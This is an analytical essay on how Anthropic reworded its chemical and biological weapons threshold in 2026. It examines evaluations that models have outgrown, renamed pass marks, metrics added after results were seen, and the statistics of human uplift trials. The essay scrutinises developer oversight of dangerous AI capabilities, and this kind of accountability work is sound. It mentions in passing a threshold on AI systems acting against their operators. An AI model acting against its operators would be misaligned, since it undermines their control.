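Other passages from February make it doubtful that Anthropic already had a settled meaning in mind and only clarified it later. The company admitted that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" showing which kinds of AI help would matter most. It also wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors", which is a judgement about helping people rather than replacing them. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic worked out its threat model in the spring, as it had said it would, and then changed the threshold to match. This would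 make version 3.3 a revision, possibly a good one.

Anthropic has used the word "clarify" loosely before. It described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would require stronger safeguards, but the first of these updates created a new threshold, CBRN-4.

It has also explained other changes much better. When it reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026, it gave two possible readings of the old phrase and stated which one it meant. When it revised that threshold again in July, it described a case in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down enough that the overall rate does not rise, and explained why this would not count. For another revised threshold, on AI systems that might act against their operators, it noted that several past models would fall under the new version, which is a small amount of re-scoring. For CB-2,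 the change log has a single clause, which does not mention what was wrong with the old wording.

### Scarce expertise and other barriers

Version 3.3 assumes that scarce human expertise "is currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. Mowshowitz disputes this. He sees the lack of a brilliant virologist as only one of many obstacles that add up to a kind of layered defence, and he thinks a well-funded state might succeed with second-rate virologists. He somewhat overstates how exceptional the specialist has to be, since he writes of scientists of Nobel Prize calibre and Anthropic's footnote allows for hundreds of suitable people. But his main point doesn't depend on this.

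Anthropic's own account of the risk partly supports him. The system card that introduced the new wording also listed tacit laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and acquisition problems among the factors that make it hard to judge real danger from test results. Tacit knowledge is a form of expertise, but the other two mostly are not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons project has to overcome four independent obstacles and has a 30% chance with each. Its overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. A model that fully replaces a missing specialist makes success at one obstacle certain, which raises the overall chance to 2.7%. A model that replaces nobody but improves the odds at every obstacle from 30% to 45% raises the overall chance to 4.1%. The second model is more dangerous, but only the first arguably meets CB-2.

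The new wording still has advantages. Any model that is useful for ordinary biology will be somewhat useful for weapons research, so a loose reading of "significantly help" in the old threshold could cover every good scientific assistant. Anthropic would have to extend its filters across much more of biology, and it had warned in February that filters on every relevant use could have "serious costs to society" by holding back beneficial research. Replacement is also easier to test than help, because testers can compare generalists who have the model with specialists, as Anthropic did in one of its exercises with Claude Mythos 5.

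However, a company that sells AI to biologists also has a commercial reason to prefer a threshold that leaves most of biology unfiltered. Anthropic could also have met the practical objection by keeping acceleration as a lower threshold with lighter consequences and adding replacement above it. It considered a similar design in its entry on automated AI research, where it wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For novel weapons, the reworded threshold no longer covers an expert team that works much faster with AI.

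The word "currently" may become a problem later. If AI models make scarce expertise easy to get, something else will become the primary barrier, perhaps money or materials. It would then be unclear what a model has to replace to reach the threshold, even if its wording stayed the same.

### Two weeks before Mythos 5

On 9 June, fourteen days after version 3.3 took effect, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of "the specific threshold in version 3.3" but was "near the border".

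Anthropic compared the old and new definitions side by side in the system card for Opus 4.8, where the rewording hardly mattered. It considered that model weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below the threshold, and ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk. In the June card, where the wording could have determined whether the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic stated only the new definition.

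Anthropic has not published anything that shows whether the people who drafted version 3.3 knew how Mythos 5 was performing. They could well have known, because the drafting and the testing very likely overlapped. The tests included red teaming by internal and outside experts, trials with teams of scientists, and an exercise graded by independent specialists, and much of this was run on an earlier snapshot of the model. Recruiting the participants, running the sessions and grading the results would be hard to fit into fourteen days, so some of the work had probably begun before 26 May. Changing the policy takes time too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the process.

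The Responsible Scaling Officer helps propose new wording and also makes the final determination on how a new model affects the risk assessment. Giving both jobs to one person makes sense because that person will know from experience where the wording is unclear. But the same person is also well placed to foresee how a change will affect the next determination. Anthropic must publish a new version of its rules by the day it takes effect and record the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice or reasons.

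An innocent explanation fits the dates equally well. Vague wording does little harm while every model is far below the threshold. Once a model comes close, someone has to decide what "significantly" means, and writing that decision down is better than leaving it to private judgement. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026, also while its models were improving quickly. A careful company and a self-serving one would both be likely to reword a threshold shortly before a borderline case, so the timing alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

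### Mythos 5 under the old wording

Anthropic did not publish a verdict on Mythos 5 under version 3.1, but its statements in the system card are strong evidence that the model would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the summary that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors"; the old threshold was the ability to "significantly help threat actors". Later in the card, it added that the model could probably accelerate well-resourced expert teams in developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Version 3.1 used expert-backed teams as its example. Under CBRN-4, acceleration alone would have been enough if the team worked for a moderately resourced state programme.

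The match is not complete. Anthropic made no finding that the resulting weapons could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19, which the old text required. It also wrote only about developing weapons, whereas the old text covered using them as well. Anthropic cited neither gap as a reason for its verdict, which it based on the model's weaknesses, mainly in producing original ideas and in strategic judgement.

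Those weaknesses are the basis for the opposite reading. They closely resemble the ones Anthropic had counted against Mythos Preview in April, when version 3.1 was in force. An assessor who applied the old threshold in June the way Anthropic had in April could therefore have placed Mythos 5 below it too. On this reading, "significantly help" had always meant supplying the expertise that a team lacks, and a model that makes capable people faster was never the main concern.

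The text of version 3.1 better supports the view that Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold, because an ordinary reader would count speeding up an expert team and materially raising its chances of success as significant help. But Anthropic would have been at least as likely to decide that the model had not crossed it, since the company had already twice set aside its uncertainty about acceleration.

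The new wording also requires judgment. Anthropic thought replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", but it placed Mythos 5 below the threshold partly because the model did not replace "most forms" of such expertise. Version 3.3 doesn't require a model to replace most forms. It concerns the particular expertise whose absence prevents someone from developing a new weapon, and that expertise could lie in one of those few areas.

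Anthropic gained only a limited benefit from its verdict that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it restricted access to the model's advanced biological abilities anyway, much as the policy promises for a model that has crossed. The verdict did let Anthropic avoid an awkward comparison with its own recommendation for the industry, which calls for a strong argument that theft of a model would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. In the same system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to admit that its most capable model fell short of what it considered safe for the industry as a whole, though this would not have broken a promise,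 because Anthropic had said it could not guarantee to follow the recommendation on its own.

### Dates and drafts that would settle it

The most useful missing fact is when someone at Anthropic first drafted the wording about replacing scarce expertise. If it was in March, before Mythos 5 had produced any results, the company cannot have fitted the threshold to that model, though it might still have had Mythos Preview in mind. If it was in mid-May, readers would also need to know when the drafters received the red-team and trial results. None of these dates could help anyone build a weapon, so the usual reason for secrecy does not apply.

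The drafts would show whether an intermediate version still covered the acceleration of expert teams and, if so, who removed it and why. The papers sent to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may contain the explanation missing from the change log. The threat model that version 3.3 is supposed to track would also help. If Anthropic had an analysis from before May with evidence that scarce expertise was the main barrier, the change would look much more like refinement. Parts of that analysis would be an information hazard, but Anthropic could publish its date and general conclusion, or show the full text to an outside reviewer.

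These records would mostly settle the question of motive. A company could rewrite a threshold to get past a launch and still describe the danger better than before, or draft one in good faith and still miss the expert team that AI makes three times as fast. Anthropic could show what the change did without releasing any internal documents. Mowshowitz had hoped the company would say so openly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and he understood that it had not. For Mythos 5, where the answer is much less obvious, Anthropic would need to publish only one sentence giving the verdict under version 3.1.

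## What happens when models outgrow a test

Tests become less useful as models improve, even if the developer never rewords a threshold. Most automated tests for chemical and biological risk are easier than the harmful tasks they stand in for. A model that fails a virology quiz is very unlikely to be able to guide anyone to a weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Once every new model passes such a test, the developer can no longer use it to rule out danger, but still has no proof of danger.

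The developer can then keep reporting the score to show a trend, change what the pass mark is used for, add new metrics, or replace the test. Anthropic did all four between February and September 2026.

### A pass mark that every model beats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts average 22.1% on it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and 39.7% for the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every model scored above the expert average, so the company reported the figures only "to measure trend".

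The expert average had become useless as a pass mark because it no longer separated old models from new ones. The questions could still measure improvement, since even the best model at the time got more than half of them wrong. Yet scores soon stopped rising. Claude Mythos Preview reached 57% in April, and the most capable models that followed it stayed between 56% and 59% through September. The scores alone don't show whether the models stopped improving at this kind of question or whether many of the remaining questions are flawed.

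The remaining differences between top models also mean very little, as Anthropic found in September. It had updated the test's software to suit newer models' settings, and it published two models' scores on both versions. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the new version, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Anthropic judged the deviations too small to matter for CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. That is probably right, but a test that ranks two models differently after a software update can't show which of them is more capable. Because Anthropic published both sets of scores, readers can see that Mythos 5's three-point gain came with the software update and doesn't reflect progress in the model.

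### The same 0.8 under a new name

In each of Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, a model uses software tools to work through a long planning problem. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and the pass mark is 0.8 out of 1. Anthropic's February Risk Report called this mark the "ASL-3 threshold", after the stronger safeguards that Anthropic had first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called the same mark a benchmark of "notable capability".

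Anthropic was already using the new name on 7 April, when it published its card for Mythos Preview, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required Anthropic to determine whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular level, so it presented tests as "rule-in" or "rule-out" evidence for that level. Version 3 still requires it to address whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic said its cards would therefore use the old terms less.

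The number itself did not move, so nobody shifted a goalpost in the most literal sense. The consequences of reaching it are another matter.

| Model | First task | Second task | Virology Capabilities Test | Name for the 0.8 mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.48 | ASL-3 threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.57 | Notable capability |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.47 | Notable capability |
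| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.56 | Notable capability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.58 (updated version) | Notable capability |

Three of these five models scored below 0.8 on the first task, and Anthropic did not relax safeguards for any of them. Since Opus 4, it has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability. In June, it wrote that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Whether a model crosses 0.8 therefore doesn't change its safeguards. A score above 0.8 only adds some support to a conclusion Anthropic has already reached.

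The "ASL-3 threshold" was thus out of date before Anthropic renamed it. Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 safeguards in February although it fell short of the threshold on one of the tasks. "Notable capability" describes the number's current use more accurately, but readers can no longer tell from the name which safeguards should follow from a high score. The label also covers two pass marks that differ in difficulty. Some of Anthropic's strongest models still miss 0.8 on one task, whereas even Sonnet 3.7 beat the virology experts comfortably.

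The pass mark doesn't seem to help much with smaller models either, for which Anthropic has to decide whether lighter safeguards are enough. In February it kept Claude Haiku 4.5, a fast and cheap model, under the lighter ASL-2 protections. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on the first virology task. Mythos 5, which is near the border of Anthropic's highest weapons threshold, scored almost the same four months later. The February figure was the best of five attempts and may not be strictly comparable, but with scores this close, the test is not much use for sorting models into safety levels.

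Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's low score to how it wrote its answers, not to a real loss of ability. The answers were shorter than those of Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.82, and often left out small steps that the marking scheme rewards. A test can therefore stop being useful before any model approaches full marks, because a newer model's style no longer fits the marking scheme. Anthropic's explanation is easier to trust because it meant setting aside a reassuring score.

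### Tests that Anthropic dropped or plans to drop

Anthropic used seven kinds of automated test for biological risk when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Three remained in September 2026, and Anthropic plans to retire one of those. Anthropic's April card left out the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also left out a set of questions on creative biology because expert red teaming had superseded it, and some short computational biology tasks because Anthropic had "new concerns" about their instructions and scoring.

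Both tests had produced alarming results two months earlier, in February. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on the creative questions, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. It reached the lower pass mark on all six computational tasks and the upper one on three. Anthropic said in April that the tests had played only a very limited role. This is easy to believe for the creative questions, because in February Anthropic had already called them a weak signal with no clear connection to a threshold. It is harder to judge for the computational tasks, because readers don't know whether the scoring flaws had made models look more or less capable than they were. Anthropic could have said which in one sentence without revealing any questions.

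Other tests moved to a different part of the document. In February, Anthropic counted BioMysteryBench, a set of difficult data-analysis problems, among its evidence about novel weapons. Opus 4.6 scored 0.62, slightly above the human baseline of 0.57. By May, Anthropic listed a version of BioMysteryBench with its general life-science benchmarks, where a high score counts as a strength. Both classifications are defensible because the skill is dual-use, but anyone who read only the chapter on weapons would have thought the test had been dropped.

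Developers may stop reporting a test soon after models outgrow it, as Anthropic did with its tests of automated AI research. These tests cover a separate danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Anthropic had used them to rule out that its models had reached a capability threshold. In April, Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task, and Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided evidence that models fell short of the threshold. It still reported some scores for comparison, but stopped in May.

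The test now due for retirement concerns how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. In September, Anthropic said the results had become an unreliable guide to whether a model's designs would work in practice. The automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work. These are good reasons to drop a test, whatever its scores.

Anthropic also changed one of this test's pass marks, apparently without announcing it. In May and June, a model reached the "high concern" level if it succeeded against every screening method for at least one of ten targets. In September it had to do so for all ten, which is much harder. In the same passage, Anthropic disclosed the software update to the Virology Capabilities Test "for transparency", but not this change. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target, and the published result does not show whether that would have counted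 as high concern in June.

The revision may be a simple correction, because under the old definitions a model could reach high concern without reaching low concern. It probably affected no decisions, since Anthropic had already said it did not rely on this test to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Still, this is the only pass mark in this group of tests that changed in substance, and readers could find the change only by comparing system cards line by line.

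### New metrics without pass marks

Passing the older tests doesn't show whether a model has reached CB-2, so Anthropic now uses two harder sequence-modelling tasks from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The tasks are unpublished, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. For the main task, Anthropic compares models with 57 human participants from what it calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. It set two pass marks for a model's average over eight attempts. The lower is the participants' 75th percentile, and the higher is the best participant's result. In April, Mythos Preview beat the lower mark but missed the higher one on both halves of the task, prediction and design.

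Anthropic originally measured how well a model's predictions matched the true values across all sequences, and how good its best design was. In May, it added metrics for the accuracy of predictions among the top 5% of sequences and the quality of the median design. It had found that these two metrics separated its most recent models better. It also argued that the top-5% metric was more realistic, because someone using such predictions would develop only the most promising candidates.

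Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidates and can make only 50. Model A ranks the 950 worst candidates almost perfectly but places the best 50 at random in the ranking. Model B ranks the poor candidates inaccurately but reliably identifies the ten best. Model A could easily get the higher score across all 1,000, although model B would be more useful to the researcher.

The new metrics have no pass marks because the old marks are based on human scores. The 57 participants had worked towards the original measures, and Anthropic has no results for them on the new ones, so any figure for the 75th percentile or the best human would have been arbitrary. It therefore applies the pass marks to the original scores and uses the new metrics only for "qualitative insights". This is a fair reason not to invent a human benchmark, but Anthropic could still have set a provisional mark in another way, for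 instance by treating a clear improvement over Mythos Preview as a reason for more tests with people. With no mark, scores on the new metrics can keep rising without reaching a level at which Anthropic has committed to being concerned.

A new metric influenced a verdict even without pass marks. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 on prediction across all sequences and Mythos Preview scored 0.768, which threatened Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview. Among only the top sequences, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, which is no better than guessing, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Anthropic presented this new analysis as a response to the first result and concluded that Opus 4.8's overall lead would not make it more helpful in practice.

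Choosing a metric after seeing the results is usually bad practice, because some metric will nearly always give the desired answer. Correlations are also noisier within a narrow slice of the data than across the whole. But Anthropic's argument about the most promising candidates would have been just as good before the test. Anthropic also kept the metric when the results were less comfortable. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 had outperformed every earlier model at predicting the best sequences, a result it could have avoided publishing by returning to the original measures. Adding the metric therefore looks like a refinement, although Anthropic first used it to support a convenient conclusion.

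The second sequence-modelling task uses the score of an existing specialised program as its pass mark and has no human baseline. Models have to beat that score using only their own reasoning. Anthropic's leading models had already outgrown the mark in the first card that reported the task, with every model from Opus 4.6 onward scoring above it. Haiku 4.5 scored below it, so the task does separate small models from large ones.

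### Inferring a model's limits from a stronger one

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Anthropic does not run them for every model. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable in the relevant skills than Mythos Preview, which had gone through the full set. If that judgement is right, Opus 4.8 cannot have crossed CB-2 either, and new expert red teaming or uplift trials would have wasted specialists' time.

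Anthropic had seemingly done the reverse in February, reserving its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier. Both choices direct trials to the models where the results could change a decision. For known weapons, those are weaker models, because the strongest would get ASL-3 safeguards anyway. For novel weapons, the open question concerns the strongest model. By September, Anthropic had made this a general practice, allowing itself to omit demanding tests if they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget, but the company has to guess what a test would find before deciding whether to run it.

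The evidence that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview was fairly strong in biology. Opus 4.8 scored higher on one of nine general life-science benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on the other seven. It also scored lower on most of the automated tests for weapons-related skills. The evidence in chemistry was thinner. Anthropic held no new sessions with chemical weapons specialists. It instead treated the earlier findings on Mythos Preview as an upper limit for Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 had not done better overall on the biological tests or on one organic chemistry benchmark.

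Mythos Preview can serve as an upper limit for Opus 4.8 only if the limit holds for every skill that matters, but Opus 4.8 scored higher on some measures. Anthropic acknowledged two exceptions. Opus 4.8 had a higher prediction score, which Anthropic discounted with the help of the new metric. It also succeeded for seven of ten targets on the DNA screening test, while Mythos Preview succeeded for none. Anthropic attributed this second gap mainly to its grading script, which had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview had chosen.

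That explanation fits the test's later history, but its timing is a little awkward. In April, Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview's result simply as a weaker performance. It blamed the script a month later, when the low score had become an obstacle to its argument. People often find errors by looking into results that surprise them, but they then look less closely at results they expected. In June, Anthropic found technical errors that had affected Opus 4.8's own scores in the May card. Correcting them made very little difference, but Anthropic had not known about them when it released the model.

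A more serious problem is that automated tests hardly measure the weaknesses that had kept Mythos Preview below CB-2, such as poor strategic judgement. Opus 4.8 could in principle have scored lower than Mythos Preview on every automated test and still had better judgement. Only people working with the model over many hours would be likely to notice, and Anthropic skipped the tests that involve such work.

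The second sequence-modelling task offers a partial answer. Some versions include extra training data that can mislead the model, so the model must also judge whether to use it. With all the data available, Opus 4.8's score fell from 0.80 to 0.75, while Mythos Preview's stayed at about 0.83. This suggests that Opus 4.8 had poorer judgement, at least on one narrow problem. Anthropic also said that preliminary results from new CB-2 tests gave it "somewhat higher confidence", but it did not publish those results in the card. This evidence makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8 was the more dangerous model, though a few days of red teaming would have provided stronger evidence.

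In June, Anthropic resumed tests with people for Mythos 5, which did advance the frontier, so its earlier decision to stop these tests was not an attempt to avoid unwelcome results.

Anthropic next compared new models with Mythos 5 or its general-access version, Claude Fable 5. At the end of June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance its frontier, and in July it described Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, largely agreed about the most worrying skills. He thought Opus 5 was weaker at tasks relevant to hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training.

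The "overall" ranking has some exceptions. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and in September Anthropic called Opus 5 its "previous best model" on the main sequence-modelling task, one of the tests meant for novel weapons. Anthropic restricts access to advanced biology research more tightly on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on "weaker models, including Opus 5". A judgement about general ability therefore helped decide how much biology Opus 5's users could do, despite these exceptions.

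OpenAI has made a similar inference in the riskier direction, from a less powerful setting to a more powerful one. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a summary from a service that tracks changes to such documents, OpenAI generally assessed GPT-5.5 Pro "by proxy" from results for the standard GPT-5.5. It tested Pro separately only where it judged that the Pro setting could materially affect risk. A reassuring result for standard GPT-5.5 does not set an upper limit on what Pro can do, so the inference depends on OpenAI correctly predicting where the extra power matters.

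## What trials with people have shown

As automated tests become less informative, developers rely more on tests in which people work with the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case for placing that model below CB-2 came from such tests. Uplift trials are the most direct of these tests.

A quiz measures only what the model knows. The specialist who writes the questions uses the right technical terms and supplies the relevant facts, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The control group in a trial usually has internet access, so the result excludes help that anyone could have found online.

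Few companies run such trials, and most of the trials are small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

The earliest trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them before presenting a much larger trial at Amazon. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. The difference between the two groups' plans was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found mild uplift at most. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts.

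These results soon went out of date. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic noted that models had improved substantially since the RAND experiment and that its own recent trials did show a gap. A null result applies to the models in the trial, so a developer that cites it two years later is citing evidence about a different product.

### Opus 4 and the mark of 2.8

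Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both with their safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25%, give or take 13 points, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, also give or take 13. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable, so Opus 4 was below the mark. But the score needed to reach the mark was:

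2.8 × 25% = 70%

The reported range for the Opus 4 group is 50% to 76%, which comfortably includes 70%. The control group's average was uncertain too. If it had been 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9, and Opus 4 would have exceeded the threshold with the same plans.

Anthropic did not explain whether the 13 points are a margin of error for the average or the spread among participants. The second reading implies a more precise result, because an average is more certain than any one person's score. Even then, with nine people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 1.8 to 3.6, so the trial could not establish whether the uplift was below or above 2.8. On the same assumptions, distinguishing 2.53 from 2.8 would take nearly 120 people per group.

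Anthropic called Opus 4's favourable result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied those safeguards anyway. Sonnet 4, with an average of 42% and an uplift of 1.7, was further from the threshold.

Every participant also made at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants had two days, while the novice in Anthropic's threat model has up to a year to find and correct mistakes. The trial is good evidence that Opus 4 made planning much easier for novices, though it provides no evidence about whether they could carry out a plan. A threat model that treated planning as a major obstacle should therefore have given planning less weight after May 2025.

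It is also unclear why 2.8 was the right number. Anthropic attributed it to an unpublished threat analysis, and its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it had hoped to use evidence from important thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but a trial this small, judged against a number that outsiders can't reconstruct, was unlikely to persuade a sceptic.

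### How the 2025 system cards stated the mark

Anthropic published marks for uplift trials in three of its 2025 system cards, and they differ in ways that matter.

| Model | Task | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | Novices plan acquisition of a weapon | Average of 80% signals danger; uplift up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | Averages of 50% and 57%; uplift about 2.1 |
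| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Same | Uplift up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8, a significant added risk | Average of 63%; uplift 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Experts plan a difficult virology task | Uplift above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 | Uplift 1.97; 5.8 critical failures |

In February, Anthropic used two scales. It had committed in advance to treating an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of danger. The figures of 2.8 and 5 came from its threat analysis and applied to a "real-world" trial, but Anthropic adopted a similar limit for its written trial as a precaution. Outside participants and Anthropic employees both took part in the written trial and got similar results. An employee got the highest individual score, 91%.

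By May the 80% average had become "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If raw uplift means the difference between the two groups, no model could have reached it, because the control group averaged 25% and the assisted group would have needed 105%. The other upper mark, five times the control group's average, was also impossible because it required 125%. If Anthropic still meant an average of 80%, Opus 4 would have reached the mark at 3.2 times the control group's average. The most likely explanation is careless wording. The wording did not affect the decision on Opus 4, but on the most literal reading, no score in Anthropic's planning trial could have shown a significant added risk.

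A change in the grading may have mattered more. Deloitte updated its rubric between the two trials, and under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53, compared with about 2.1 in the February card. Publishing this figure is a form of re-scoring, and Anthropic deserves credit for it, but the company kept the pass mark at 2.8. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, the old one would have given about 3.5, well over the pass mark. This estimate is speculative, because the two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may cover different participants and the rubric may not affect every model equally. Still, a developer can change the outcome of a trial by changing the rubric, even if the pass mark stays the same.

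Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and ran only automated tests. It explained in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that the model was not different enough from Opus 4 to require a new assessment.

The November trial, for Opus 4.5, recruited experts with PhD-level training, and its result counted towards ASL-4 rather than ASL-3. The assisted group averaged 0.668 out of 1, just short of the threshold of about 0.678, which was double the control group's score. Anthropic had set this threshold in advance, but called it highly conservative and said it "may update this threshold". Giving notice is better than changing a threshold silently, but it also weakens the commitment, especially when the next model is likely to exceed the threshold.

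By April 2026, participants using Claude Mythos Preview in the virology trial had averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the model's system card. If Anthropic still counted failures out of 18, this was below the November mark of 4.5 and would have been an "important signal". But in April Anthropic listed the virology trial under known weapons, which its lower threshold covers. For novel weapons, it used a new trial in which people with biology PhDs devised catastrophic scenarios. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

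The reclassification makes sense because the virology task involved a virus that scientists had already described in print. Anthropic argued that a higher threshold would be meaningless if the skills for the lower one were enough to reach it. It also conceded that under "a very literal reading" of its CB-2 wording, many models already gave significant help, and seven weeks before revising the text, it announced that it would probably do so. However, the virology trial stopped counting towards the higher threshold at about the time a model reached one of its marks.

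Anthropic's later account of its 2025 models is harder to reconcile with the expert trials. As WDBO reported, the company wrote in September 2026 that models such as Opus 4 had been "well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user" in dangerous biological research. Yet experts with Opus 4 had scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, close to the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a signal. The company could reply that planning a known task is not research, and that the expert who tested Opus 4 for help with novel weapons found only limited uplift, but "well below" is still too confident a description given the trial results.

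### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All the trials so far tested written plans. Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks, but everyone did surprisingly well, with or without AI, so it could not show much. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They had to work out how to do five harmless laboratory tasks without instruction, and three of these formed a core set that stands in for more dangerous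 work. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

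The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a tripling, but weak evidence against a moderate one, such as a doubling. Someone who had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of a tripling at about 22%. The same calculation for a doubling lowers its chance only from 50% to about 40%.

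The secondary results mostly favoured AI. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

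Hong and colleagues then pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the estimate fits the other findings better than the conclusion that AI had no effect.

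The upper end of that range is slightly below 2.8. Anthropic derived its mark for a real-world trial, so the laboratory study arguably tests it better than the company's own planning exercise. The result suggests that the models of mid-2025 were on the acceptable side of the mark, but there are several reasons for caution. The estimate applies to one task, and making a weapon involves many. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be almost 2.9 times as high, though the estimate for the actual core set was only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one project.

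They also had only 156 hours over 39 sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, whereas Anthropic's threat model allows up to a year. If AI mainly helps people get through the early steps faster, as the secondary results suggest, a longer trial could let the AI group finish more tasks, but it could also let the internet group catch up.

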